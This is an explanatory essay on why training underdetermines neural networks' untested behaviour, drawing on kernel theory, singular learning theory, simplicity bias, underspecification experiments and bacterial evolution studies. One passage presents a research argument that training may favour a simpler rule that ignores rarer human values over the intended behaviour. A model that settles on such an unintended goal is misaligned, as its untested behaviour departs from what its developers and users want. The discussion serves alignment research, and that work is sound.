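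With learning rate η and error r on one noisy example, a step multiplies the imbalance 2a² − (v1 + v2)² by exactly 1 − 2η²r². The imbalance shrinks towards zero as long as errors persist, while v1 − v2 stays fixed. Suppose the network starts at a = 2, v1 = 0.5 and v2 = 0, where it fits perfectly and returns 1 on the input (1, 0). Label noise gradually moves it to about a = 0.84, v1 = 0.84 and v2 = 0.34, where it still fits on average but returns 0.71 on (1, 0). With a learning rate of 0.01 and label errors of about 0.5, the imbalance halves roughly every 14,000 steps.

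Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, derive a more general version for networks trained to reproduce their input. The gradient has no component along the set of solutions when the weights are on the set, but it has one when they are off it, and that component grows with their distance from the set. Noise that moves the weights off the set therefore produces a random walk along it. In their network, this walk only rotates the internal representation and leaves the output unchanged, so the drift is harmless.

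Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, measured how much real image classifiers retain of their starting point. They trained a nine-layer network on small photographs and varied the scale of its initial weights from 0.1 to 2.5. With a low learning rate and minibatches of 128, every version fitted more than 99.5% of the training images, but accuracy on held-out images fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 barely changed the gap. Training with Adam reduced it to 4.3 percentage points, and a well-tuned standard training recipe with weight decay eliminated it.

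Weight decay has roughly the same effect in the classifier as in the two-feature model, where the fraction of the initial difference that survives is e^(−T). T is the decay coefficient times the sum of the learning rates over all steps. At a T of about 0.94, the classifier's gap was 17.4 points, and the surviving fraction in the two-feature model is 39%. At a T of about 4.7, the gap was less than 1 point, and the fraction is 0.9%.

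Das and colleagues varied only the scale of the initial weights. When accuracy no longer depends on that scale, two runs may still disagree about individual images, so closing the accuracy gap doesn't show that a training recipe determines the model's output on every untested input.

### The neural tangent kernel

For a large network, the output is a complicated function of the weights. If training moves each weight only a little, however, a straight-line approximation around the initial weights is accurate. A training step on one input x′ then changes the output on another input x in proportion to

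K(x, x′) = the sum, over all weights w, of (∂f(x)/∂w) × (∂f(x′)/∂w).

Researchers call K the neural tangent kernel. It is large when the same weights affect both outputs in the same direction, and zero when a training step on x′ does not change the output at x. It therefore measures how strongly an untested output is tied to a tested one, and is the counterpart of a correlated response in biology.

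Let f0 be the network before training, X the training inputs and y their correct answers. With squared error and small steps, training ends at

f(x) = f0(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f0(X)).

The last factor is the initial network's error on the training inputs. The matrix K(X, X)⁻¹ corrects for overlap between those inputs, and K(x, X) carries the correction to the new input.

In the two-feature model, K(x, x′) is x1x1′ + x2x2′. For the training input (1, 1) and the new input (1, 0), K(x, X) is 1 and K(X, X) is 2. With initial weights (0.9, −0.3), the model outputs 0.6 on the training input and 0.9 on the new one. The formula gives 0.9 + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 1.1, as before.

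Rearranging the formula separates the part that comes from the data from the part inherited from the initial weights:

f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y + [ f0(x) − K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ f0(X) ].

The bracketed term is inherited from the initial weights. It is the initial output on x minus the value that would be predicted for x from the initial outputs on the training data. In the example, the data contribute 0.5 and the initial weights 0.6. Changing the labels would change the first term but not the bracketed term, and longer training doesn't remove the bracketed term.

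If the initial weights are random and centred on zero, the bracket averages to zero across seeds. Yang and Salman (2019) state in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* that the average output of very wide networks after training is the kernel's prediction, which is the first term. In this setting, all the variation between repeated runs comes from the inherited part. If K(x, X) is close to zero, training leaves the output on x near f0(x).

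The formula becomes exact as the layers become infinitely wide, and Yang and Salman cite experiments in which it also predicted the behaviour of wide but finite networks. But it assumes that K stays fixed, so the network never learns new internal features. K changes even in the three-weight network above, where the kernel between (1, 0) and (1, 1) falls from 4.25 to 1.71 as noise moves the weights. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, think feature learning is probably important to why neural networks beat other methods on large datasets. The formula also leaves out weight decay, which removes the inherited part. For a large modern model, the formula helps explain one mechanism but is not reliable for calculating outputs.

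### Singular learning theory

The kernel describes solutions close to the starting point. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, instead compares how much of the space of weights each solution occupies. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) use it to argue that training can favour a simple solution over the intended one, even when the intended one has a lower loss.

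The theory concerns Bayesian inference. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights, and increases the probability of weights that predict the data well. The result after n examples is the posterior. For the region around a given solution, the negative logarithm of its posterior probability is approximately

n × loss + λ log n,

plus a constant that is the same for every region. (Log is the natural logarithm, and the loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives the correct answer.) The posterior prefers the solution with the lowest total.

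The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how precisely the weights have to be set. As ε gets smaller, the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. Suppose a model has two weights and the loss rises with the square of the distance from the solution in every direction. Making ε 100 times smaller shrinks the region tenfold in each direction and 100-fold in area, so λ is 1. In the two-feature model, only the sum of the weights affects the loss. The region shrinks tenfold in one direction and not at all in the other, so λ is ½. A low λ means a broad basin, and in this theory a solution in a broad basin counts as simple.

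Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.001 higher than a complex one, and its λ is lower by 5. Relative to the complex solution, the higher loss lowers its log posterior by 0.001n and the lower λ raises it by 5 log n. The simple solution therefore has the higher posterior probability as long as n / log n is below 5,000, which holds until n is about 54,500. The odds reverse abruptly around that point, from about 60 to 1 in favour of the simple solution at 50,000 examples to about 150 to 1 against it at 60,000.

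If the two solutions have exactly the same loss, the switch never happens. The odds in favour of the simpler one grow as n^5, so more data of the same kind strengthens the preference for it. A behaviour that the training signal leaves open can therefore become increasingly predictable. In the two-feature example, however, every perfect model has the same λ, so only the prior distinguishes between them.

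Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply this to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems try to do what people want. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, and a rule that ignores the rarer ones may fit nearly as well with a much lower λ. Training might then settle on that rule even though only the intended behaviour fits all the data. Here the training signal does constrain the behaviour, but too weakly to overcome the difference in complexity. The argument depends on the undesirable solution being simpler, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think is reasonable to expect but do not measure.

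It also depends on the hypothesis that gradient training behaves like Bayesian inference. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the weights that the posterior favours. Their main evidence for a connection is an experiment by Carroll and colleagues on transformers, the type of network used in language models. The transformers first approached a general solution with a low estimated λ, then moved to a memorised one with a higher λ. The theory predicts this order if more training steps act like more data. This one result supports the general picture, but it doesn't justify using the formula to predict when a language model will switch solutions.

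### What random weights compute

Another way to find which solutions occupy the most space is to set a network's weights at random and record the function it computes. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) did this for a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38.

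Some functions came up repeatedly, although if all functions were equally likely, even ten billion random parameter settings would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. The formula that Valle Pérez and colleagues fitted to the frequencies implies that the most common function appears about once in 89 draws, and that probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude. The common functions were simple, in the sense that a compression algorithm could greatly shorten the list of their 128 outputs. The mathematical bound behind this result also describes how RNA sequences map to folded shapes, so the bias resembles evolution's bias towards frequent phenotypes.

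Mingard and colleagues tested whether the bias also shapes trained networks. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. The training signal does not constrain the outputs on the test inputs, so about 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training data perfectly. A learner that picked one of these functions at random would get half of the test outputs right on average. The trained networks did much better than that when the target function was simple, but poorly when it was very complex.

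To check the cause, Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by using a different type of neuron and much larger initial weights. The networks still fitted the training half, but they made more mistakes on simple targets. Even in these networks, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function.

Even such a strong bias can be too weak to favour simple functions overall, because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. If each has probability 2^(−K), every level of complexity is equally likely. If each has probability 2^(−0.9K), complexity 100 is 32 times as likely as complexity 50. Mingard and colleagues found that ordinary networks are close to the balanced case, and that combining this prior with the training data predicted fairly well how complex the trained networks would be. The bias doesn't fix every output,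 since a thousand runs on the same 64 inputs, with different initial weights, ended at many different functions.

One objection is that not all neural networks have the bias. Yang and Salman showed that it depends on the type of neuron, the size of the initial weights and the depth. With one type of neuron, a deep network with large random weights computes something like white noise. Mingard and colleagues used this dependence in their own experiment, and they describe the network with large weights as artificial. The objection limits the claim but doesn't refute it for ordinary settings. *Neural Redshift* (2024) found a form of the bias in common architectures with random weights, and *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) traces it mainly to the choice of activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's total input into its output.

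A more serious objection is that gradient descent may not find typical solutions. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) sampled random weights until a network fit a training set of up to 32 examples. These networks did worse on new data than networks trained by gradient descent.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) extended the comparison to 600 examples, using a sampling method from physics. The networks had tens of thousands of weights, each either 1 or −1. The table compares the base network's held-out accuracy on handwritten digits for a typical random solution and for gradient descent on the full training set.

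| Training images | Typical random solution | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

The gap shrank from 30 points to 13.5, and it also shrank in most of the other comparisons. Gradient descent contributes a bias of its own when there is little data, but the architecture and the data account for more of the result as the amount of data grows. The shape of the network matters too, so there is no general rule. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network, and proves that random solutions generalise badly when the network is wide relative to its depth and well when it is deep relative to its width.

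A preference for simple functions also doesn't guarantee the behaviour a developer wants. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks trained on data where a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the answer perfectly. The networks relied almost entirely on the simple feature. Scrambling it reduced their performance to about chance, while scrambling the complex features left performance perfect. The two-feature model relies on both features equally only because they are equally simple and have the same scale. In the cow example, if grass is easier to detect than the shape of a cow, a network may ignore the cow, and it would probably do so in every run.

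*Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes work in which transformers' bias toward simple functions was so strong that they failed to learn certain patterns from noisy data.

### Where the comparison with evolution holds

The comparison between evolution and gradient training holds well for untested behaviours that are tied to tested ones, but the two differ on the rest. A population can contain both tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators, and selection can favour one over the other when defectors arrive. A single model has only one response ready, so the nearest equivalent of the population's variety is a set of models from separate training runs.

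Large populations gather at robust genotypes, and noise can similarly move a single model toward robust weights, provided that errors persist and the training steps are large enough. In the three-weight network, (v1 + v2)² + 2a² measures how sensitive the training output is to small changes in the weights. Label noise lowers it from 8.25 to 2.83, the lowest value among all perfect solutions.

In evolution, drift overwhelms weak selection, but gradient steps are directed, so even the smallest average slope eventually has an effect. Suppose one training input in 10,000 is (1, 0), with correct answer 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, the error on that input takes about 139,000 steps to halve once the model fits everything else. So whether a rare test has any effect depends on how long training lasts, whereas in evolution it depends on population size.

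Reinforcement learning relies more on trial and error, as evolution does. The model tries actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A reader of Kaj Sotala's essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* points out that in a basic version of this method, the reward only sets the size of each update, and the actions the model took determine its direction. The likelihood of an action it never tries can change only indirectly, just as selection cannot favour a variant before mutation has produced it.

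Gradient descent differs most from evolution where the gradient is zero. A trait that no longer affects fitness tends to decay, because mutations that damage it are neutral and accumulate. Plain gradient descent leaves a behaviour that no longer affects the loss as it is, unless the behaviour is tied to others that training still tests. Weight decay and noise can also change it. Longer training therefore doesn't necessarily make untested behaviour more random, and with weight decay it can make separate runs more alike.

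Pretraining makes the starting point even more important. Developers usually train a language model on a huge collection of text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. In the kernel formula, f0 is then the pretrained model, and the inherited part comes from what it learned from the text. The behaviour that fine-tuning leaves open is therefore seldom arbitrary, because pretraining has usually shaped it already, though not necessarily in the way the developers want.

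Selective breeding is arguably a closer comparison than natural selection. Breeders choose which traits to reward and in what surroundings, as developers choose training data and rewards. Dogs were bred largely to live and work with people, and most breeds seldom attack people unprovoked. Breeders never selected dogs for trying to maximise their number of descendants, so it would be odd to call it a failure that dogs don't try to.

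Sotala expects a trained image classifier to match the goal of its training more reliably than evolved traits match reproductive success, because the trainer keeps rewarding the same thing, while what natural selection favours can change. Pollution made dark colouring an advantage for England's peppered moths, and cleaner air later made it a disadvantage. Another reader objects that a creature can understand what selection favours and still not pursue it. For example, very few men try to have hundreds of children by donating sperm, although it would be easy and would greatly increase their genetic fitness.

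Training is more like breeding than natural selection in that people choose the test. This gives some reason for optimism, because a breeder who notices a bad trait can start selecting against it, and a developer can likewise add a test for a known problem. But breeding is no better than natural selection as a guide to traits that nobody checks. Breeders still depend on random mutation, and because they often work with small populations, drift is stronger than in most wild species. Until a developer adds a test, the untested behaviour depends on the initial weights, the optimiser and whatever the model learned before.

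## Evolution experiments on traits that were never selected

When a species loses an ability it no longer uses, the likely explanation is either that drift let damaging mutations accumulate or that the loss is a correlated response to selection on something else. Cooper (2014), in *The Origins of Specialization*, mentions blind cavefish as an unsettled case. Biologists can rarely tell the two causes apart in wild species because they see only the outcome. With laboratory bacteria, they can watch the loss happen and compare the result with a living ancestor.

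### Twelve populations fed on glucose

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. Each lives in a small flask of liquid containing a little glucose, the only food there that the ancestor could use. Every day, researchers move a hundredth of each population to fresh liquid, where it grows back to its old size in about 6.6 generations. They also freeze samples that can be thawed and revived. By 2019 the populations had passed 72,000 generations.

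In nature, *E. coli* has to digest many foods and survive many poisons. In the flasks, most of these abilities no longer affect fitness, a condition biologists call relaxed selection. The populations started out almost identical and live under the same conditions, so they differ mainly in which mutations happened to arise and spread, much as repeated training runs may differ only in the random seed.

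If untested abilities decline as a correlated response, the losses should come early, when the bacteria adapt fastest, and be similar across populations, because selection often favours mutations in the same genes. If drift is responsible, the losses should build up steadily, differ between populations and occur faster where mutations are more frequent. The last prediction can be checked because six of the twelve populations became mutators, meaning they evolved faults in DNA repair that raised their mutation rate about 100-fold.

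At the normal mutation rate, drift is slow. The ancestor's genome acquires about one mutation every 1,000 generations. Even if all of these were neutral, a population would fix only about 20 in 20,000 generations, spread over more than 4,000 genes. Suppose damage to any one of ten genes impairs growth on a particular food. A given population then has about a 5% chance of losing the ability to grow well on that food by drift, and the chance that all twelve populations lose it is less than one in a trillion.

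Cooper and Lenski published the first large test in 2000. They used a commercial kit with 95 foods, in which a dye reacts when bacteria respire. After 20,000 generations, many populations had declined on the same foods, and most of the declines had come early. Mutators did slightly worse than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. These results suggested that the declines were correlated responses, meaning that adaptation to glucose had made the bacteria worse at using other foods.

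### How the choice of assay reversed the conclusion

Leiby and Marx repeated the respiration test in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution* (2014). They found that the evolved bacteria scored worse than their ancestor even on glucose, although their fitness on glucose had risen by about 70% in the first 20,000 generations. One population had also evolved the ability to eat citrate, another ingredient of the liquid, but its respiration score on citrate was no different from those of populations that couldn't eat it.

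They therefore measured growth rates directly, in shaken liquid, as in the original experiment. In 156 of 702 combinations of strain and food, the bacteria respired but did not grow. Where the two tests agreed on whether a strain could use a food, respiration explained only 18% of the variation in growth rate.

At 20,000 generations, the respiration test showed declines in an average of 11.3 of the 12 strains on each food, but growth rate had declined in an average of only 5.3. Across all strains and foods, Leiby and Marx counted 165 gains in growth rate and 99 losses. By 50,000 generations there were 119 gains and 167 losses, and most of the losses were in mutators.

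| Strains | Generation | Faster than ancestor | Slower than ancestor | Share slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal mutation rate | 20,000 | 118 | 58 | 33% |
| Mutators | 20,000 | 47 | 41 | 47% |
| Normal mutation rate | 50,000 | 80 | 52 | 39% |
| Mutators | 50,000 | 39 | 115 | 75% |

The respiration test was misleading because the evolved bacteria had become worse at reacting with the dye in the kit's unshaken plates, whatever the food. This one change looked like dozens of parallel losses, which had been the main evidence for correlated responses, so that conclusion no longer held. Leiby and Marx concluded that the decline was mainly caused by drift and took most of 50,000 generations to become obvious.

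The choice of foods makes the result more convincing. Most were foods on which the respiration test had shown parallel losses, so slower growth should have been especially common if that test had been accurate.

A further experiment supports the role of drift. Random changes to a protein often make it less stable, and unstable proteins tend to work better at lower temperatures. One mutator population had acquired 513 protein-altering mutations by generation 40,000. Leiby and Marx lowered the temperature from 37 degrees, at which the mutators had evolved, to 30 degrees. The 50,000-generation mutators then improved relative to the ancestor in 98 cases and got worse in 37. Strains with normal mutation rates split almost evenly, with 56 cases improving and 57 getting worse. Cooling also restored growth in 35 of the 61 cases where a mutator had completely lost the ability to grow on a food.

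Some mutations that help on glucose also help on other foods, for instance by improving an uptake system that several sugars share, which could explain some of the many gains. Some of these foods may also have been present during the experiment, because *E. coli* releases acetate as it grows and dead cells release other compounds. The most consistent gain by 20,000 generations was on acetate, so selection may have been acting on the ability to use it all along.

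Leiby and Marx also tried to predict which abilities would decline. They used a computer model of 2,382 chemical reactions in *E. coli* to estimate how differently the bacteria process each food compared with glucose. The estimates failed to predict either the gains or the losses. Even in one of the best-studied organisms, it is hard to predict which untested abilities depend on the tested one.

Cooper accepts that growth rate is the more reliable measure and that drift turned the mutators into glucose specialists, but he still attributes some early losses to selection. Leiby and Marx agree in a few cases, such as ribose, a sugar that every population soon lost the ability to use. Trade-offs between environments aren't universal in other organisms either. Visher and Boots (2020), in *The problem of mediocre generalists*, report that a virus's fitness on one host can be positively related,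 negatively related or unrelated to its fitness on another.

### Antibiotic resistance without antibiotics

The same twelve populations have never encountered antibiotics in their flasks. In *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, Lamrabet, Martin and colleagues (2019) tested 15 antibiotics on one strain from each population at 2,000 generations and one at 50,000. The lowest dose that stopped growth was lower than the ancestor's in 201 of 360 comparisons, the same in 114 and higher in 45.

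This time the evidence favours a correlated response. Average resistance fell by almost half in the first 2,000 generations, when the bacteria were adapting fastest, and by only about another quarter in the next 48,000. Mutators lost no more resistance than the other populations. Side effects of adaptation therefore seem to explain most of the decline in resistance, whereas drift seems to explain most of the same bacteria's decline on other foods. Knowing that selection on a trait has been relaxed isn't enough to predict which process will change it.

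Correlated responses can also preserve or even create an untested ability. Researchers had selected the ancestor for high streptomycin resistance in the 1960s, and all twelve populations kept that resistance unchanged for 50,000 generations. Selection can remove resistance mutations because they often slow growth, but an earlier ancestor had acquired a second mutation that offset this effect and made losing the resistance harmful. Some populations also became resistant to a virus they had never been exposed to, because they made less of a surface protein that helps the cell take up maltose and that the virus uses to attach to the cell.

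The direction of change differs between experiments. Lamrabet and colleagues discuss a study by Knöppel and colleagues, who grew 52 populations of *E. coli* and *Salmonella* without antibiotics for 500 to 1,000 generations. In 520 comparisons, resistance increased in 18 and decreased in 3. The two studies used different bacterial strains, growth media and drugs, any of which could explain the different results. A side effect that is reliable in one setting may therefore not carry over to another.

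Card, LaBar and colleagues (2019), in *Historical contingency in the evolution of antibiotic resistance*, asked how easily the bacteria could regain the resistance they had lost. They exposed the ancestor and 50,000-generation strains from four populations with normal mutation rates to increasing doses of four antibiotics, then measured how much resistance the best mutants gained in one round. If the strains that had lost the most resistance had the most room to improve, they should have gained more than the ancestor.

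In general, they did not. The results depended on the population and the drug, in ways that nobody could have read off from the initial resistance. With ceftriaxone, three of the four populations tended to gain less than the ancestor. With ampicillin, two seemed to gain more, although both drugs attack the cell wall. (Only one of these two gains was statistically significant, and only when considered on its own.)

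One population had particular difficulty evolving resistance to tetracycline, so Card and colleagues thawed samples from its early history. The difficulty was present in one of two samples from generation 1,500 and in every sample from generation 2,000 onwards. By generation 10,000, a round of selection multiplied resistance by less than half as much as it did in the ancestor. Before selection, all but one of these samples were exactly as resistant as the ancestor, so a test of resistance alone would have missed the change. Similarly, two models with the same score may respond differently to the same further training.

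Part of the cause was that a strain from generation 2,000 reached only about half the ancestor's cell density in the test cultures, so there were fewer cells in which a resistance mutation could arise. Card and colleagues identified three candidate mutations but did not establish which was responsible.

Donofrio, Blasius and colleagues (2026), in *Antibiotic susceptibility of Escherichia coli is affected by evolutionary history*, took strains from five of the populations, plus the original ancestor, and let them evolve for another 1,000 generations. Half of the new populations were short of carbon, as in Lenski's flasks, and half were short of nitrogen. The nitrogen-starved bacteria became 56% fitter in their new conditions, but their antibiotic resistance did not differ from that of the carbon-starved ones. Resistance depended instead on which population the bacteria came from. Sensitivity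 to one drug, erythromycin, varied almost eightfold between populations that had spent 50,000 generations in identical conditions.

Donofrio and colleagues also found a problem with the 2019 comparison, in which Lamrabet and colleagues had used a single strain to represent each population. In one mutator population, that strain was more resistant than all seven others that Donofrio and colleagues tested, so it would have made mutators look more resistant than they typically are. This weakens the evidence against drift a little, but the new data don't show a link to mutation rate either, since the most and least resistant populations were both mutators. The early timing of the losses is also still hard to explain by drift.

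### Adaptation, chance and history

Comparing twelve populations shows how much a trait varies, but not whether the variation would disappear if the populations evolved in a new environment. Travisano, Mongold and colleagues (1995) introduced a way to test this in *Experimental tests of the roles of adaptation, chance, and history in evolution*. Researchers choose several ancestors with different pasts, start several populations from each, and let them all evolve in the same new environment.

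Adaptation is the change in the overall average. Chance is the variation between populations that share an ancestor, and history is the variation between the groups descended from different ancestors. Suppose three ancestors have values of 2, 6 and 10 for some trait, and each founds two populations. If the pairs end at 19 and 21, 20 and 20, and 19 and 21, adaptation has raised the average by 14 and erased the effect of history. If they end at 1 and 3, 5 and 7, and 9 and 11, the average has not changed and history accounts for most of the variation.

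In one experiment, researchers took a strain from each of Lenski's twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose. Each strain founded three populations, which then lived on the sugar maltose for 1,000 generations. The twelve strains initially differed widely in fitness on maltose because they had not been selected for it, but their descendants soon reached similar levels. Travisano (1993) estimated in his dissertation that adaptation mattered almost five times as much as ancestry for their final fitness, and ancestry three times as much as chance.

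Travisano and colleagues also measured cell size, which is only weakly related to fitness and so was under little selection. History and chance had a stronger influence on cell size than on fitness. After 1,000 generations, the differences in fitness had nearly disappeared, but much larger differences in cell size remained. The comparison is fair because both traits were measured in the same populations.

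*The roles of history, chance, and natural selection* (Santos-Lopez, Marshall and colleagues, 2021) applied the design to *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a dangerous hospital bacterium. The six ancestors had evolved resistance to the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, three while floating freely in liquid and three in biofilms, the layers that bacteria form on surfaces. Each ancestor then founded three populations that were exposed to rising doses of a new drug.

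After three days of low doses of one such drug, ceftazidime, history accounted for 61.7% of the variation in resistance to it and selection for 30.7%. By day twelve, the dose had risen to four times what would have stopped the ancestors from growing. This stronger selection reduced history's share to 31.4%, while selection's share rose to 47.8%.

Resistance to drugs that were not in the liquid depended on how closely those drugs were related to the drug that was. Ceftazidime also raised resistance to imipenem, a related drug, and selection was again the largest influence. But in populations that evolved with imipenem, resistance to ciprofloxacin did not change on average, and history accounted for 75% of the variation. Two of the populations that had previously lived in biofilms had become more sensitive to ciprofloxacin.

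These percentages depend on the ancestors chosen. When the ancestors differ more at the start, history accounts for a larger share of the variation, even if selection acts in the same way. This may be why later experiments disagree about whether selection erases the effects of history. Travisano's strains had evolved separately for only 2,000 generations. *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* (2022) started from four natural strains of *E. coli*, added one of three beneficial mutations or none, and let three copies of each combination evolve for 2,000 generations in each of four environments. In these 192 populations, even fitness depended on both the original strain and the added mutation, but only the effects of the added mutations followed a predictable pattern.

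*Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins* (2021) reports an experiment on reconstructed ancient proteins in which starting points and chance events outweighed selection's tendency to produce the same result each time.

Other results depend on whether researchers look at genes or traits. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* (2013) found that a virus's past affected the mutations it acquired but not the traits it ended up with. *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories* (2016) also found that the past affected genes and traits differently in bacteria.

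Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, explain why populations under the same selection can end up either alike or different. If an environment has only a few very good solutions, selection may lead populations to them from almost any starting point. If the order in which mutations arise makes some later changes possible and rules out others, the populations can diverge.

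### Building up hidden variation and then testing it

The experiments on Lenski's populations measure hidden differences that happened to accumulate. Other researchers have deliberately built up conditionally neutral variation and then changed what they selected for. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) reviews an experiment by Zheng, Payne and Wagner (2019) on a fluorescent protein in *E. coli*. In some populations, the gene first accumulated mutations that didn't affect the protein's function, so the protein still glowed yellow. Zheng and colleagues then selected for green fluorescence.

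The populations with hidden variation turned green faster and reached a higher level than populations without it. They also had more varied sets of mutations, whereas the others tended to converge on the same few. Both groups faced the same selection for green, so the differences came from the earlier mutations. Hidden variation can therefore make evolution both more successful and less predictable.

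Genes that are freer to mutate don't always evolve new traits faster. Li and colleagues also describe bacteria that carried two copies of a fluorescent protein gene. With a spare copy, more mutations survived selection, but these bacteria did not consistently evolve a new colour faster, and often one copy stopped working. In another experiment, proteins that had evolved under strong selection for yellow became more tolerant of mutations and so evolved a new colour sooner. Variation that keeps the protein working seems to be more useful than variation that accumulates because the gene isn't under selection.

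Hayden and colleagues (2011) found a similar benefit in RNA enzymes, RNA molecules that speed up chemical reactions. According to *Using genomics to characterize evolutionary potential for conservation of wild populations* (2014), populations with a lot of hidden variation adapted to a new chemical environment six times as fast as populations with little. Because these were populations of molecules rather than organisms, the result covers how sequences respond to selection but not the many ways one gene's effects depend on others in a cell.

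*Cryptic genetic variation shapes the adaptive evolutionary potential of enzymes* (Baier, Hong and colleagues, 2019) examined natural variation in a family of enzymes that bacteria use to destroy antibiotics such as penicillin. Six members of the family were within a factor of two of one another at this job, but they differed about 20-fold on another reaction, for which they had presumably never been selected.

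Baier and colleagues then evolved four of the enzymes for the untested reaction. In each round they mutated the gene at random, discarded variants that no longer protected bacteria from a low dose of antibiotic, and kept the best of 396 remaining variants. After two rounds, VIM2, which started out best at the untested reaction, had improved only 4-fold. NDM1 and EBL1, which started out worse, had improved 210-fold and 310-fold.

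The researchers continued with VIM2 and NDM1 for eight more rounds. NDM1 improved roughly 3,600-fold and VIM2 35-fold, so NDM1 went from about four times worse than VIM2 to about 28 times better. The two enzymes had no mutations in common. The most important early mutation in NDM1 improved it about 25-fold but made VIM2 three times worse. Initial performance on the new test was therefore a poor predictor of how much each enzyme could improve.

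The final enzymes also differed in how well they worked at 37 degrees, which this selection had not tested because Baier and colleagues grew the bacteria at 30 degrees throughout. At 37 degrees, the evolved versions of NDM1 performed significantly worse because less of the enzyme stayed dissolved in the cell, while those of VIM2 performed about as well as they had at 30.

Each enzyme evolved only once, so luck might explain some of the gap. To check, Baier and colleagues repeated the first round with three new sets of mutants for each of the two enzymes. Most of the improved variants had mutations at positions that had also mutated in the original run, and these positions differed between the enzymes. This suggests that the starting sequence affected the first steps, but it may not account for the whole 100-fold difference in improvement. It is also unclear whether the original differences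 between the enzymes arose by drift or as a side effect of selection, as may have happened with the roundworm gene *nath-10*.

Bendixsen, Collet and colleagues (2019), in *Genotype network intersections promote evolutionary innovation*, mapped the sequences between two RNA enzymes in much more detail. One enzyme cuts itself, and the other joins itself to another piece of RNA. The researchers chose a version of each that worked well, and these two versions differed from each other at 14 positions. They then made all 16,384 (2^14) combinations of those differences and measured how well each performed both reactions.

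More than half of the sequences, 9,032, showed some activity for both functions, though usually very little. No sequence did better than the reference version at both. The distance to a new function depends on how much activity is required. If a sequence has to match the reference, the genotype networks for the two functions are about seven mutations apart on average. If a tenth of that activity is enough, most sequences are within one or two mutations of the other network.

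The measurements also showed that self-cutting was much harder to improve by small steps. Self-cutting had 982 local peaks, which are sequences that any single mutation makes worse, while joining had only 68.

Bendixsen and colleagues simulated on a computer how 1,000 molecules would evolve if they reproduced according to the measured activities. When selection switched from self-cutting to joining, populations often reached the best sequence. When it switched from joining to self-cutting, every population got stuck at a low level for the full 1,000 generations.

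They then added a period of drift before the switch. Populations that drifted for longer, and so had more hidden variation, adapted faster on average. After as few as 400 generations of drift, some reached the best self-cutting sequence, which none had done without drift. But drift also left some populations on lower fitness peaks than they would have reached otherwise.

Bendixsen and colleagues measured the activity of these RNA molecules directly, but the benefit of drift is a prediction from the simulations. It assumes that more activity in a test tube means more offspring, which they did not test in any organism. They also built their set of sequences around one already known to perform both reactions, and allowed only two of the four RNA letters at each varying position. Two functions chosen at random might be much further apart, and using all four letters might open paths around some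 of the peaks.

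## Classifiers that score alike and fail differently

Repeated training runs are machine learning's equivalent of Lenski's twelve populations. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues compared such runs for image classifiers, medical models and language models. They named the problem "underspecification", now the usual term in machine learning.

### One recipe, many seeds

Each time, they trained a set of models with one recipe, confirmed that the held-out scores were nearly equal, and compared the models on stress tests. They then asked whether the models differed more on the stress test than on the held-out test, whether the held-out score predicted the difference, and whether sampling noise could explain it.

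In one case, D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger model pretrained on a much bigger collection, 30 times. They stress-tested the models on corrupted versions of the ImageNet test photographs and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

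| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict which runs would be most accurate on the corrupted ones. BiT had much higher average accuracy than ResNet-50, but its runs still differed from one another, and on images with altered contrast they differed more than ResNet-50's did.

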